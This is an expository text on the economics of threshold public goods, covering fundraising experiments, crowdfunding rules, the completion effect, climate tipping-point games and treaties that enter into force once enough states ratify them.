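Rondeau and List concluded that challenge gifts work and matching gifts do not, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The challenge gift attracted seven more donors than the plain appeal, out of 750 letters, which could easily be chance, and the difference between the challenge and the match was not statistically significant. The target had the clearest effect. Supporters gave much more on average when the letter mentioned $5,000 than $2,500, even though the smaller sum would have reached the same number of children.

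In the laboratory, halving the target while keeping the $9 reward made almost no difference, and neither kind of large gift raised contributions. The students knew exactly what success was worth to them, so they could learn nothing about quality from a large gift or a high target. Sierra Club supporters had to guess how good the programme was, and may have taken a bigger budget as a sign of quality. None of the four groups of supporters came near its target. The club had based the targets on its past response rate of 13% to 14%, but fewer than 5% of supporters replied.

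Matching looks better in a campaign without a target. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) wrote to 50,083 past donors to an American civil liberties organisation, which kept all donations. Two-thirds of the letters offered a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. The offer raised the response rate from 1.8% to 2.2% and the money raised per letter by 19%, from $0.81 to $0.97, not counting the matching money.

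The size of the match made no significant difference. Donors gave $0.94 per letter at one to one, $1.03 at two to one and $0.94 at three to one, even though the price of getting an extra dollar to the charity fell from 50 cents at the lowest rate to 25 cents at the highest. If donors had been calculating what their money would buy, the better rates should have changed how much they gave. A match raised revenue per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and had almost no effect in the others. Fundraisers who want more small gifts probably gain nothing by offering more than a one-to-one match.

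### Signing up for green power

Niagara Mohawk, a New York power company, needed $864,000 for its GreenChoice programme. Rose, Clark and colleagues (1999), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods*, describe this as 12,000 customers, or 1% of the total, paying $6 a month for a year. The company would use the money to build a renewable energy plant for 1,200 homes and plant 50,000 trees, and any surplus would also go to planting trees. It would refund everyone if too few customers joined within a year.

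Before the company suspended the programme, the researchers telephoned a random sample of households near Buffalo, explained the scheme and offered to enrol them. The results can be compared with an earlier market forecast and with the company's own recruitment.

| Method | Share of customers signing up |
|---|---|
| Forecast from market research, for a tree-planting scheme at $6 a month | 17% |
| Offer by telephone, among the 142 who completed the call | 20.4% |
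| Offer by telephone, counting those who refused to take part as saying no | 16.2% |
| Company's bill inserts and brochures | Less than 3.3% |
| Needed to reach the target | 1% |

Surveys usually overstate how many people will pay for green power, and the market researchers' sample had more than twice the normal share of environmentally minded customers. Even so, their forecast was close to the actual sign-up rate by telephone. Sign-up rates differed widely between people who heard the offer from a caller and people who got a leaflet. None of the 142 respondents remembered hearing of GreenChoice. The company had run into financial trouble and cancelled most of its advertising, so the low sign-up rate is weak evidence about whether customers wanted to free-ride.

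The telephone result also does not show that the campaign would have met its target, because customers could cancel at any time and the company never collected any money. A similar scheme in Traverse City, Michigan, paid for a windmill with 200 subscribers, and about 5% of those who signed up later backed out. A second local scheme, in Fort Collins, Colorado, attracted enough subscribers for two turbines. Both towns had an easier task than Niagara Mohawk, whose service area covered more than half of New York State.

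It is also unclear how much the threshold helped. Rose and colleagues note that 5.6% to 10% of customers joined a green power scheme in another study, which explained the scheme fully but set no target. That study concerned a different programme, though, and the Buffalo callers never tried an offer without a threshold. When they asked customers about the minimum number of participants, about 16% said it made them more interested and 27% said less. For the refund, the figures were 46% and 9%. Yet of the two, only interest in the minimum predicted who signed up. Rose and colleagues took this as evidence that a threshold increases participation, but people already keen on the scheme may have been more inclined to like its terms.

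### All-or-nothing against keep-it-all

Crowdfunding offers many more campaigns to study and allows a comparison between Kickstarter's all-or-nothing rule and keep-it-all, under which the founder keeps whatever comes in. Backers have more reason to worry under keep-it-all, because a founder with half the money may be unable to deliver. *All-or-Nothing vs Keep-It-All* (2016), a theoretical comparison, concludes that this lowers what backers are willing to pay. However, partial funding gives the founder some cash, which the founder may pocket, and evidence that people want the product.

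Cumming, Leboeuf and Schwienbacher (2020), in *Crowdfunding models*, add that all-or-nothing funding puts more of the risk on the founder. They expect this to encourage larger pledges and so let founders set larger goals. They also treat the choice of rule as a costly signal, because a founder who doubts that a project will reach its target has more to lose by choosing all-or-nothing. An organiser who offers a refund bonus takes a similar risk, since the bonus must be paid if the campaign fails.

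If founders choose in this way, a simple comparison of success rates is misleading. Suppose strong projects reach their target 60% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time, whichever rule they use. If 80% of all-or-nothing projects are strong but only 20% of keep-it-all projects are, their success rates will be 50% and 20%. This gap comes entirely from selection, meaning that the founders who pick one rule differ from those who pick the other. A founder with a weak project who switched to all-or-nothing would still succeed 10% of the time. Statistical controls for the type of project or the size of its target can reduce the problem, but they can't account for what a founder privately knows about the project.

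The success rates that platforms publish are even less useful for this purpose. Kickstarter reports the share of its projects that get funded, but all of them use all-or-nothing, so the figure alone can't show how that rule compares with keep-it-all. Comparing it with the rate on a keep-it-all site would mix up the effect of the rule with differences in the founders, backers and kinds of project on each site. "Success" also means something different under each rule. A founder who raises $6,000 towards a $10,000 target has failed under both, but keeps the $6,000 under keep-it-all.

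The Florida trial was in effect a small randomised test of the two rules, so it avoids the selection problem. Groups with a refund faced all-or-nothing, and groups without one faced keep-it-all. All-or-nothing attracted more in pledges but left the centre with less money, because two of its three campaigns failed. With 67% seed money, where both campaigns succeeded, all-or-nothing brought in $290 more. A fundraiser who is fairly sure of reaching the target therefore has reason to prefer all-or-nothing, but keep-it-all has an advantage when part of the money would be useful. However, the donors were supporting a university, and people buying a gadget in advance may care more about whether the project can go ahead.

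### Small gifts and other reasons to give

In the three postal campaigns with targets, only two of the 22 groups of households reached their targets. Both were in Florida, started with two-thirds of the money already in hand, and exceeded their targets by $485 and $775. The largest gift in that campaign was $250, so no single gift decided the outcome in either group. In the groups that failed, a donor who had foreseen the result would have had no strategic reason to give. Thirty-seven households nevertheless gave towards the computers that had only 10% seed money, and their groups raised 7% and 14% of what they needed.

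People evidently give for other reasons, such as the satisfaction of giving itself, which economists call "warm glow". Rose and colleagues saw signs of it in a classroom version of the green power scheme. They gave each of 100 students $5 and a chance to pay $3 into a fund that needed 40 contributors, with a refund if too few joined. Forty-seven paid, including some for whom the fund was worth less than $3. When asked afterwards how many others they thought had joined, no student answered 39, the only number that would have made their own payment decisive.

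This limits what charity campaigns can show about larger commitments. Most of the gifts were under $50, and a donor who loses $20 to a failed appeal loses little, especially if the charity spends it on something else worthwhile. A refund should be worth more to someone risking a large sum, and Cadsby and Maynes found that refunds mattered most in the laboratory when the target was high. Refunds may therefore matter more at higher stakes than their modest effect in Florida suggests. Warm glow, however, probably can't be relied on to make up for a large personal loss.

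Wealthy donors offer a partial check on these findings, and they matter because the richest 10% of donors give 90% of the charitable money in the United States. Levin, Levitt and List studied more than 5,000 wealthy donors to a university campaign in *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*. Like small donors, they did not find the price of giving especially important. Signs of a programme's quality influenced what they gave. Unlike small donors, they changed only how much they gave, not whether they gave, and often did so after a long delay.

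Trust in the organiser also matters more in some settings than in others. A Kickstarter backer doesn't have to rely on the founder for a refund, because the site takes the money only if the campaign succeeds. Donors in Florida were dealing with a university, but Life Goes On was unknown to most of the households it wrote to. People may doubt an unknown organiser's promise of a refund as well as its project.

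Some donors respond when they learn their money would be decisive. After the Australian campaigns failed, the charity wrote to tell donors how much their group had raised. Two of them then offered to give an amount equal to the target.

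## Contributing over time and the completion effect

The two Australian donors who offered to cover a whole target learned the running total only after their campaign had failed. Most campaigns publish the total as they go, so people can wait, watch what others give, and give again. In most of the theory so far, everyone chooses once, at the same time.

When people contribute in instalments, it matters whether they can get an instalment back. Contributors never get a sunk contribution back, even if the group misses its target, whereas Kickstarter collects a pledge only if the total reaches the target by the deadline. An organiser can collect money either way, but time and work are usually sunk. A volunteer cannot recover a weekend spent raising a dike, nor can a developer that pauses for six months recover that time.

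### Working back from the last payment

The two households again each value a lamp at $150. They now take turns, once a month, to put money into a jar or pass, and money in the jar can't be taken back out. Neither likes waiting, so a benefit or expense counts for 20% less than it would a month earlier.

Suppose the jar is nearly full. The household whose turn it is can close the gap and get $150 worth of light now. If it passes, its neighbour will close the gap next month, which is worth $120 to it today. Passing costs the household only $30, so it will close a gap of at most $30, even though the lamp is worth $150 to it.

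Now suppose the gap is larger. The household can pay it down to $30 and let the neighbour finish next month, which brings $120 less the payment. Or it can pass, let the neighbour pay the gap down, and put in the last $30 itself two months from now. That is worth 64% of $120, or $76.80, so the household will pay at most $43.20. The same comparison works for every earlier payment. (Paying the whole gap sometimes comes out exactly equal to paying part of it. The table assumes that the household then pays the smaller amount.)

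| Payment, counting back from the end | Most a household will pay | Largest gap the payments can close |
|---|---|---|
| Last | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Second to last | $43.20 | $73.20 |
| Third to last | $27.65 | $100.85 |
| Fourth to last | $17.69 | $118.54 |
| All earlier payments together | Under $31.46 | Under $150 |

The two households never close a gap of more than $150, the amount one of them would have paid alone, however many payments they make. If the lamp costs $200, neither contributes anything, although together they would gain $100 from it. They do fund a $100 lamp, in payments of $26.80, $43.20 and $30, but it arrives two months later than it could have.

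Admati and Perry showed in *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991) that partners may leave worthwhile projects unfinished when they take turns contributing and their contributions are sunk. They also studied a "subscription game", in which partners pay only if and when their commitments cover the cost, and found that its outcome is efficient.

The reason lies in how much more a household will pay after its first contribution. If it has already sunk $100 in the jar, the lamp is still worth the full $150 to it, so it is as willing to pay as before, and the neighbour can wait for it to pay again. If the $100 is only a pledge, the household still has to pay that money, so it will add at most $50 more, for a total of $150. The neighbour must then cover the rest of the $200.

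### Small steps and a jump at the end

A project can still succeed when contributions are sunk. Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that people could build trust by splitting a large contribution into small ones. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), in *Giving Little by Little*, quote his example of two parties who each agree to send the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Either might cheat once the other has paid. If they pay in small instalments, each can "try the other's good faith for a small price", and neither risks more than one instalment at a time.

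A selfish player will skip the final instalment because there is nothing left to lose by doing so. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat to stop paying does not deter anyone from skipping the instalment before it either, and the arrangement unravels back to the start. Marx and Matthews, in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), showed how a jump in benefit at completion can prevent this. In their model, every player can contribute in each period and sees only the running total. If the players have similar preferences, a long horizon and enough patience, there are equilibria in which they essentially complete the project.

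Duffy and colleagues turned the theory into a game for three players with six chips each. A player earns 10 cents for each chip they keep. Each of the first 11 chips in the group account pays every player 5 cents. The twelfth pays every player 15 cents, which includes a 10-cent bonus for completion, and brings each player's total from the account to 70 cents.

If the players choose only once, the project fails. A player who closes a gap of two chips pays 20 cents and gets 20 back, and closing a larger gap loses money. So three players will contribute at most six chips in total, and the project needs 12.

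With four rounds, each player can put in one chip per round and stop if the total falls behind. If everyone does this, each earns 90 cents. A player who drops out in the first round earns 70, in the second 75, in the third 80 and in the fourth 85. The last chip is worth contributing because it costs the player 10 cents and brings in 15. Without the jump it would bring in only 5, so players would keep it, and they would then have no reason to contribute in earlier rounds. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, so in theory the group can succeed but won't necessarily do so.

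The experiment had 240 players, who each played 15 games with changing partners.

| | Groups that reached 12 chips | Groups that reached 10 or more | Average group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, with jump | 0% | 0.7% | 3.0 chips |
| Four rounds, with jump | 12.7% | 29.0% | 6.5 chips |
| One round, no jump | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.7 chips |
| Four rounds, no jump | 6.0% | 15.7% | 5.2 chips |

Playing four rounds roughly doubled contributions both with and without the jump, contrary to Marx and Matthews's theory. At first sight, Schelling's idea fits better. In the four-round game with the jump, players contributed 38% of the time if another member had just given something and 14% of the time if nobody had.

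Duffy and colleagues then ran the four-round game without the jump and without telling players what the others had given until the game was over. Groups still averaged 4.2 chips, so about 60% of the gain from having four rounds appeared even though players could not test one another's good faith. They suggest that having four chances to give may simply lead players to give more, some of it by mistake. The remaining gain may well come from trust, but four sessions of each version are too few to tell. Success was rare in every version, and even in the best one, seven groups out of eight failed to finish.

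### Effort that rises with progress

Contributions may also come slowly because a large one can lead the other player to stop. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) analyses a game in which two players take turns contributing, and either can end the game and keep the benefit of what they have built so far. The more one player gives, the more attractive stopping becomes for the other, so each keeps every contribution small enough that the other still wants to continue. As in Marx and Matthews's model, this works only if completion brings a jump in benefits. Otherwise nobody makes the last contribution, and so nobody makes any.

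A 2015 model by the economist George Georgiadis predicts that people work harder as a project nears completion. Georgiadis and Powell give a simple version in *Lecture Notes on the Dynamic Provision of Public Goods* (2019). Members of a team choose at every moment how hard to work. Doubling the effort quadruples its cost, and the reward arrives only when the job is done. Because people are impatient, a close reward motivates them more than a distant one.

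Suppose two people would each get 150 from finishing a job of 60 units, and they discount the future at 10% per period. In one equilibrium of the model, each starts at about 1.2 units of effort per period and ends at about 3.2, and they finish after 15 periods. A person working alone would not start a job longer than about 55 units, so there is a second equilibrium in which neither person does anything.

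Each member's early work also encourages the others to work harder later, because it brings the reward nearer. Free riding has the opposite effect, and it gets stronger towards the end, when effort is most burdensome. If a team shares a fixed reward, adding members therefore makes each person work harder while the goal is distant and less hard when it is close. At every stage, each member works less than would be best for the team.

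### What the completion effect is

The completion effect is the rise in willingness to contribute as contributions approach the threshold. Argo, Klinowski and colleagues (2020), in *The Completion Effect in Charitable Crowdfunding*, use the term more narrowly, for the extra amount donors give to reach the target exactly. They call the gradual rise before that point the "goal gradient".

Pledges can speed up late in a campaign for reasons other than the completion effect. In herding, people give because others have given. People may also learn about quality, taking the money already raised as evidence that the project is good, as the households in Florida may have done with seed money. Both effects grow with the total, and neither should stop at the target. If anything, someone buying a gadget should be keener after the target is reached, because the founder will then have the money to make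 it. A deadline rush depends on the time left, so it can happen when the gap is still large. The completion effect differs in that giving falls once the group has reached the target, so the natural test is to compare giving just before the target with giving just after.

Kuppuswamy and Bayus (2017), in *Does my contribution to your crowdfunding project matter?*, proposed that people give when they think their money will make a difference. They found that support for Kickstarter projects rose as the projects approached their goals and dropped significantly afterwards. Dai and Zhang (2019), in *Prosocial Goal Pursuit in Crowdfunding*, followed 28,591 Kickstarter projects at half-hour intervals. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, a typical project took 2.39 times as long to go from 100% to 105% of its goal as to go from 95% to 100%. The figure was 2.92 in categories where backers were more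 inclined to help. Dai and Zhang conclude that backers want to help the creator as well as get the product. Greenbaum (2019), in *Olin research*, quotes Zhang's advice that creators should tailor their campaigns to bring out this desire to help.

Helping isn't the only reason for the slowdown. Deb, Öry and Williams (2021), in *Aiming for the Goal*, tracked 30,897 Kickstarter campaigns at twelve-hour intervals and separated donations, which buy nothing, from purchases of rewards. Donations fell once a campaign had reached its goal, as expected if donors care about success, but purchases fell too. Deb and colleagues suggest that founders may advertise less after succeeding, and that the cheap offers run out. The share of reward levels that had sold out rose from 1.5% to 9.8% immediately after success. The 2.39 figure presumably includes some of these effects, so it overstates how much backers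 care about completion itself.

### Landing exactly on the target

Argo and colleagues compared two charity websites with different rules about targets. On Benevolent, an American site, people on low incomes ask for a specific item, such as work tools or dentures. If a request doesn't reach its target within 90 days, the money goes to somebody else. On JustGiving, a British site, people raise money for charities through events such as marathons. The charity keeps everything raised, so reaching the target changes only what the page shows.

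| | Benevolent | JustGiving |
|---|---|---|
| Donations studied | 3,161 | 510,786 |
| Average gift that did not complete the target | $51 | $38 |
| Extra given by a donor who landed exactly on it | $78 (154%) | $12 (32%) |
| The same, among donors who gave both kinds of gift | 34% | 39% |
| Completing gifts that matched a suggested amount | 26% | 70% |
| Earlier gifts that matched a suggested amount | 87% | 75% |

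The JustGiving result is more informative, because a donor there cannot be pivotal. A £37 gift that brings the page to a round £500 gives the charity no more than £37 given at any other time. Argo and colleagues infer that people enjoy finishing a campaign. Gifts that landed exactly on the target also made up 1.9% of donations, compared with the 1.1% predicted by the trend.

The 154% figure for Benevolent calls for more caution. When a request is $130 short, only a $130 gift can meet the target exactly, so completing gifts come disproportionately from people who could afford to fill a large gap. The study also covered only campaigns that succeeded. Comparing gifts among donors who gave both completing and non-completing gifts addresses part of this problem, and reduces the effect on Benevolent to 34%, close to the 39% on JustGiving. That is a more believable effect size for the satisfaction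 of finishing, though the Benevolent estimate is based on only 504 gifts.

### How campaigns stall

The final totals of Kickstarter campaigns cluster near zero and at exactly the goal, and few fall just short. One would expect this if doubt about a campaign's success discourages pledges, and the lack of pledges increases the doubt. Deb and colleagues' model explains how that happens even though backers get their pledges back if the campaign fails.

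In the model, pledging means giving up another use of the money. If the product would leave a buyer $40 better off and the alternative purchase $10 better off, the buyer should pledge only if the campaign has at least a 25% chance of succeeding. If the chance looks slightly lower, this buyer stays away, and the next one faces a larger gap than if this one had pledged, with less time left to close it. Later buyers then stay away too, and the campaign fails even if many people would have liked the product.

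A donor who wants the campaign to succeed can prevent this by giving just enough to persuade the next buyer whenever the campaign falls behind. In the model, holding money in reserve and giving it as needed works better than giving it all at the start or at the deadline. A comparison of 30-day campaigns by when they reached their goals shows how much donors do to rescue campaigns that fall behind.

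| | Reached goal in first 3 days | In between | In last 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 1,371 | 3,123 | 2,236 |
| Average goal | $8,148 | $8,383 | $11,119 |
| Average raised, as a multiple of the goal | 7.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Share of the money that came from donations | 10% | 22% | 37% |

Much of the apparent rush of customers at the deadline is friends, relatives and well-wishers donating to close the gap. Deb and colleagues estimate that 73% of the campaigns that succeeded at the deadline would have failed without donations. Founders can't count on having such donors, and early refund bonuses are another way to get people to pledge earlier.

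### Running a campaign in stages

Early money does more good than late money in most of these models because it changes what later contributors expect. In the jar example, a $100 gift towards the $200 lamp would leave a gap that the two households can close on their own, so the lamp would get built. Poliquin (2022) found that the earlier a Kickstarter project reached 20% of its goal, the better its odds of success, with the first week as the key milestone. But good projects also raise money faster, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that early money helps. Deb and colleagues cite better evidence from a 2014 experiment, in which donations to Kickstarter projects affected their chance of attracting further contributions.

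Showing a campaign's progress can discourage contributions as well as encourage them. Players in Duffy and colleagues' study gave much less often when nobody else had just given. Deb and colleagues find that hiding the total from buyers can either raise or lower a campaign's chance of success. An organiser who expects a slow start might therefore do better to collect the first pledges privately and include them in the total when the page opens.

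Intermediate targets can give a long campaign more than one goal to complete. In earlier experiments that Duffy and colleagues review, people cooperated more when the stakes of a prisoner's dilemma were split over two plays, and making the first play the smaller one helped. But a stage probably has to be worth something by itself. Donors on Benevolent who brought a request to exactly 50% behaved like any others and kept to the suggested amounts. Half the money for a wheelchair is no use to the person who needs one. If a campaign lights half the street first, however, the households keep those lamps even if the second stage fails, although the second stage then has only the remaining lamps to offer contributors.

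Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang (2014), in *Project design with limited commitment and teams*, show that a manager has an incentive to extend a project as the team makes progress, because people close to the end are willing to do a little more work. Contributors who expect this have less reason to start. A fixed target, announced before the first contribution, protects them, and it matters most when they can't recover their contributions.

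## When nobody knows where the threshold lies

The organiser of the street lights chose how many payments they would need, but nature sets some thresholds, as the river did for the dike. The polar ice sheets may collapse above some concentration of carbon dioxide, and a fish stock may die out below some number of fish. AI may also have a level of capability beyond which it becomes dangerous. Scientists know these thresholds roughly at best. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) cites an estimate of 350 to 550 parts per million for the ice sheets.

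Suppose the cost of the street's lights depends on what workers find when they dig up the road. The number of $100 payments needed is equally likely to be six, seven, eight, nine or ten, and the households must pay before the digging starts, with no refund. If at least five others pay, a household's payment adds a one-in-five chance of getting the lights, which is worth $30 to that household. If fewer than five others pay, the payment adds nothing. Not paying is therefore a dominant strategy, although each of the ten households would gain $50 if they all paid, so the households face a prisoner's dilemma. Two equally likely numbers would be enough to cause this, since a payment would then add at most a one-in-two chance, worth $75.

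Uncertainty can also raise contributions if the good is valuable enough. If each household valued the lights at $600, a one-in-five chance would be worth $120, so it would be an equilibrium for all ten to pay. With a known threshold of eight, only eight would pay. McBride (2006) proved a general version of this result in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*. Experiments have mostly found the opposite. Mantilla reviewed them in *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* and found that uncertainty reduced efficiency in most settings.

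### A known target and a risk of loss

Much of the research on natural thresholds builds on a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Each player in a group of six had €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, without talking to the others. If the group raised €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

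| Chance of loss if the group fails | Average payoff if nobody gives | Payoff if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at the two lower risks are unsurprising because players had no financial reason to reach the target. Half the groups also failed at 90%, which is harder to explain. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, attributed this to players not being allowed to talk.

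A later experiment supports him. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) ran almost the same game, but players could propose a non-binding group target before the first and sixth rounds. All ten groups raised at least €120, and seven raised exactly that. Communication may not fully explain this success, because players who missed the target lost 90% of their remaining money for certain, instead of facing a 90% chance of losing all of it. But *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results, although it did not sway committed free riders.

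### Barrett's argument about treaties

Barrett asked whether fear of a catastrophe could hold a climate treaty together. He starts from a known threshold. If countries' combined emission cuts fall short of it, each country suffers a large loss. No country can reach the threshold alone, so if the others do little, each does little too. But if the others' cuts leave a gap that one country's share would exactly fill, that country is pivotal, and it will do its share as long as its loss from the catastrophe would exceed the cost of its cuts. There are two equilibria, and every country prefers the safe one. Since countries can negotiate, a treaty only has to coordinate them on the safe equilibrium, and no country gains by breaking the treaty afterwards.

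A country might still refuse to sign and hope that the others will act. Barrett addresses this with a version of Milinski's game in which players can sign a treaty. If all six sign, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one stays out, the other five can pay €84 between them and leave a gap of €36. The outsider keeps €4 if it fills the gap and expects to keep €4 if it doesn't, and Barrett assumes that it fills the gap. It ends up €16 worse off than if it had signed.

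This depends on the five committing first. If the outsider could commit first to paying nothing, the five would do better to pay €24 each and keep €16 than to accept the loss and keep €4 on average. Barrett justifies this order on the grounds that treaties are binding in international law, while a country outside the treaty has made no promise.

The catastrophe must also be bad enough that each country would rather do its share than let it happen. In Barrett's main example, 20 countries must each cut 30 units to reach a threshold of 600, at a cost of 450 each. Every unit cut also brings each country a benefit of 1 by slowing ordinary warming. A country that cut only one unit, the amount it would choose for itself, would save about 449 and lose 29 of these benefits, so it will do its share only if the catastrophe would cost it about 421 or more. The countries as a group gain from avoiding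 the catastrophe if it would cost each of them at least 50. Between 50 and 421 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and in this example no treaty in Barrett's model can get them to the threshold.

Uncertainty about the damage changes none of this if countries care only about average outcomes, because they can use the average loss instead of the exact one. Uncertainty about the threshold matters much more. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 550 to 650. Complete safety requires 650 units, or 32.5 from each country. A country that provides slightly less saves a net 31.5 per unit, and each missing unit raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. It will provide its full share only if it would lose at least 3,150 in a catastrophe.

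| Threshold | Loss per country that makes full safety worthwhile for the group | Loss needed for each country to do its share, in Barrett's table | The same, calculated per unit as above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 421 | 421 |
| 590–610 | 55 | 8,703 | 590 |
| 550–650 | 78 | 9,923 | 3,150 |
| 500–700 | 113 | 11,560 | 6,800 |
| 450–750 | 153 | 13,323 | 10,950 |

Barrett's figures for the narrow ranges seem too high. His 8,703 is 20 times what a country would save by dropping to one unit, as if its withdrawal raised the chance of catastrophe by only one in twenty. With a range of 590 to 610, withdrawal would make the catastrophe certain. His own equation for a country's best choice gives 590. His figures for the wide ranges still support his conclusion that uncertainty can undo a treaty that everyone wants, but a little uncertainty appears to do much less harm than his table implies.

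### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the argument on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could give up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip given paid each member €0.05, and each member lost €15 unless the group gave 150 chips. Players first exchanged non-binding proposals and pledges.

Eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than they had pledged. When the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, groups proposed an average of 166 chips but gave an average of 77. Across the two versions with a random threshold, 16 of 20 groups gave too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance of avoiding it, and all four suffered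 it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. An expensive chip costs its giver a net €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/R, so giving it is worthwhile only if R is at most about 15.8.

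| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of safety, so behaviour changed sharply near the point the theory predicted. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they are probably the same groups.

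Later experiments let people contribute over ten rounds, and the effect was weaker. In Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, groups gave an average of €121 when the threshold was €120. They gave €101 when the threshold was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240, and only €83 when nobody knew the odds because a student in another room had decided how many balls of each value went into the bag for the draw. Two groups with known odds reached €120, but none with unknown odds did.

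When the threshold was random but the odds were known, a group did best on average by raising €100 rather than €120, because each euro it gave left it with less to protect. Groups that knew the odds gave about that much on average, although totals ranged from €58 to €122. When nobody knew the odds, 40% of players said they had cut their giving because others gave little, compared with 3% when the threshold was certain. Under both kinds of uncertainty, groups that gave more in the first round also gave more later, but their proposals predicted later giving much less well.

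Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the game with 240 people. Groups had an average 90% chance of avoiding the loss when the threshold was $120 and 42% when it could be anything from $0 to $240. In two other versions, the researchers narrowed the range halfway through, as better science might. The chance was 38% when they narrowed it to $84–$156 and 61% when they narrowed it to $108–$132, but with ten groups per version the gain over 42% could be luck. With the $108–$132 range, $22 from each player would have guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups gave enough.

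The 42% is much higher than the near-zero chance in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, but part of the difference comes from the threshold ranges. Hurlstone and colleagues' range started at $0, so every dollar contributed lowered the risk of missing the threshold, whereas the first 100 chips in the 100–200 game did not.

If narrowing the range of possible thresholds helps, somebody has to pay for the research. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models populations whose members can pay to learn the threshold. Knowing it benefits a member only if it changes their decision to contribute, so the knowledge is never worth more to them than the cost of contributing. In the model, information made groups more successful when it was cheap and less successful when it was expensive. When buyers shared what they learned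 with their group, cooperation took hold at lower levels of risk, but sharing also means that people can free ride on research into the threshold.

### Agreeing on a number

A contract can replace an unknown threshold with a chosen one. For example, the street's organiser could agree to start digging only if a stated number of households have each paid $100, and otherwise to return the money.

| Payments the contract requires | Chance they are enough | What that chance is worth to a household | Gain to a pivotal payer |
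|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40% | $60 | −$40 |
| 8 | 60% | $90 | −$10 |
| 9 | 80% | $120 | +$20 |
| 10 | 100% | $150 | +$50 |

Without the contract, a payment could raise the chance of getting the lights by at most one in five. Under a contract for ten, each payment makes the difference between certainly getting the lights and not getting them, so every household is pivotal again.

The number of payments set in the contract may still be wrong. With a contract for eight, nobody wants to be the eighth to pay, and if eight households did pay, each would have a 40% chance of losing $100 and getting nothing. The refund doesn't protect them, because it applies only if fewer than eight households pay, and the organiser has already spent the money on digging. With a contract for ten, any household can block the project, and if all ten pay when six payments would have been enough, the street spends $400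 too much.

As with a take-it-or-leave-it offer to holdouts, people must also believe that the organiser would cancel if too few people signed. That is hard to believe if nine households sign a contract for ten, because each of the nine would gain $20 on average by going ahead anyway. A natural threshold avoids this problem because nobody can waive it.

Agreeing on a number achieves little if missing it has no consequences. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments cited a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted the number to come from science because a political one would not be credible. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that science had not identified 2°C as the danger point, and within a year negotiators were discussing 1.5°C. The Accord relied on voluntary cuts and imposed no penalty for missing the target.

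Barrett joked that governments could solve the problem of an unknown threshold by building a "Doomsday Machine" that would set off a catastrophe at a chosen concentration of greenhouse gases. Treaty negotiators can create a threshold with milder consequences, for example by delaying every member's obligations until a chosen number of countries have joined.

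## Treaties that take effect only when enough states join

A state usually joins a large treaty in two steps. First it signs, which signals that it intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Later, often after a vote in parliament, it ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to its obligations. States don't always ratify the treaties they sign. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never ratified it.

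Most treaties between many states enter into force only when enough of them have ratified, a condition that economists call a minimum participation rule. Until then, a state that has ratified has no obligations under the treaty, as Diallo explains in a thesis on these clauses. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, cite a count by Rutz in which nearly all environmental treaties had such a rule.

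*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) classes these rules as provision-point mechanisms. Ratifying is much like pledging $100 in the dark street example, because a state that has ratified owes nothing if too few others do. For example, the High Seas Treaty, which protects ocean life outside national waters, needed 60 ratifications. According to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*, the sixtieth came on 19 September 2025, and the treaty took effect 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. Until then, the states that had ratified early risked little more than the effort of ratifying.

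### Why treaties stay small without a rule

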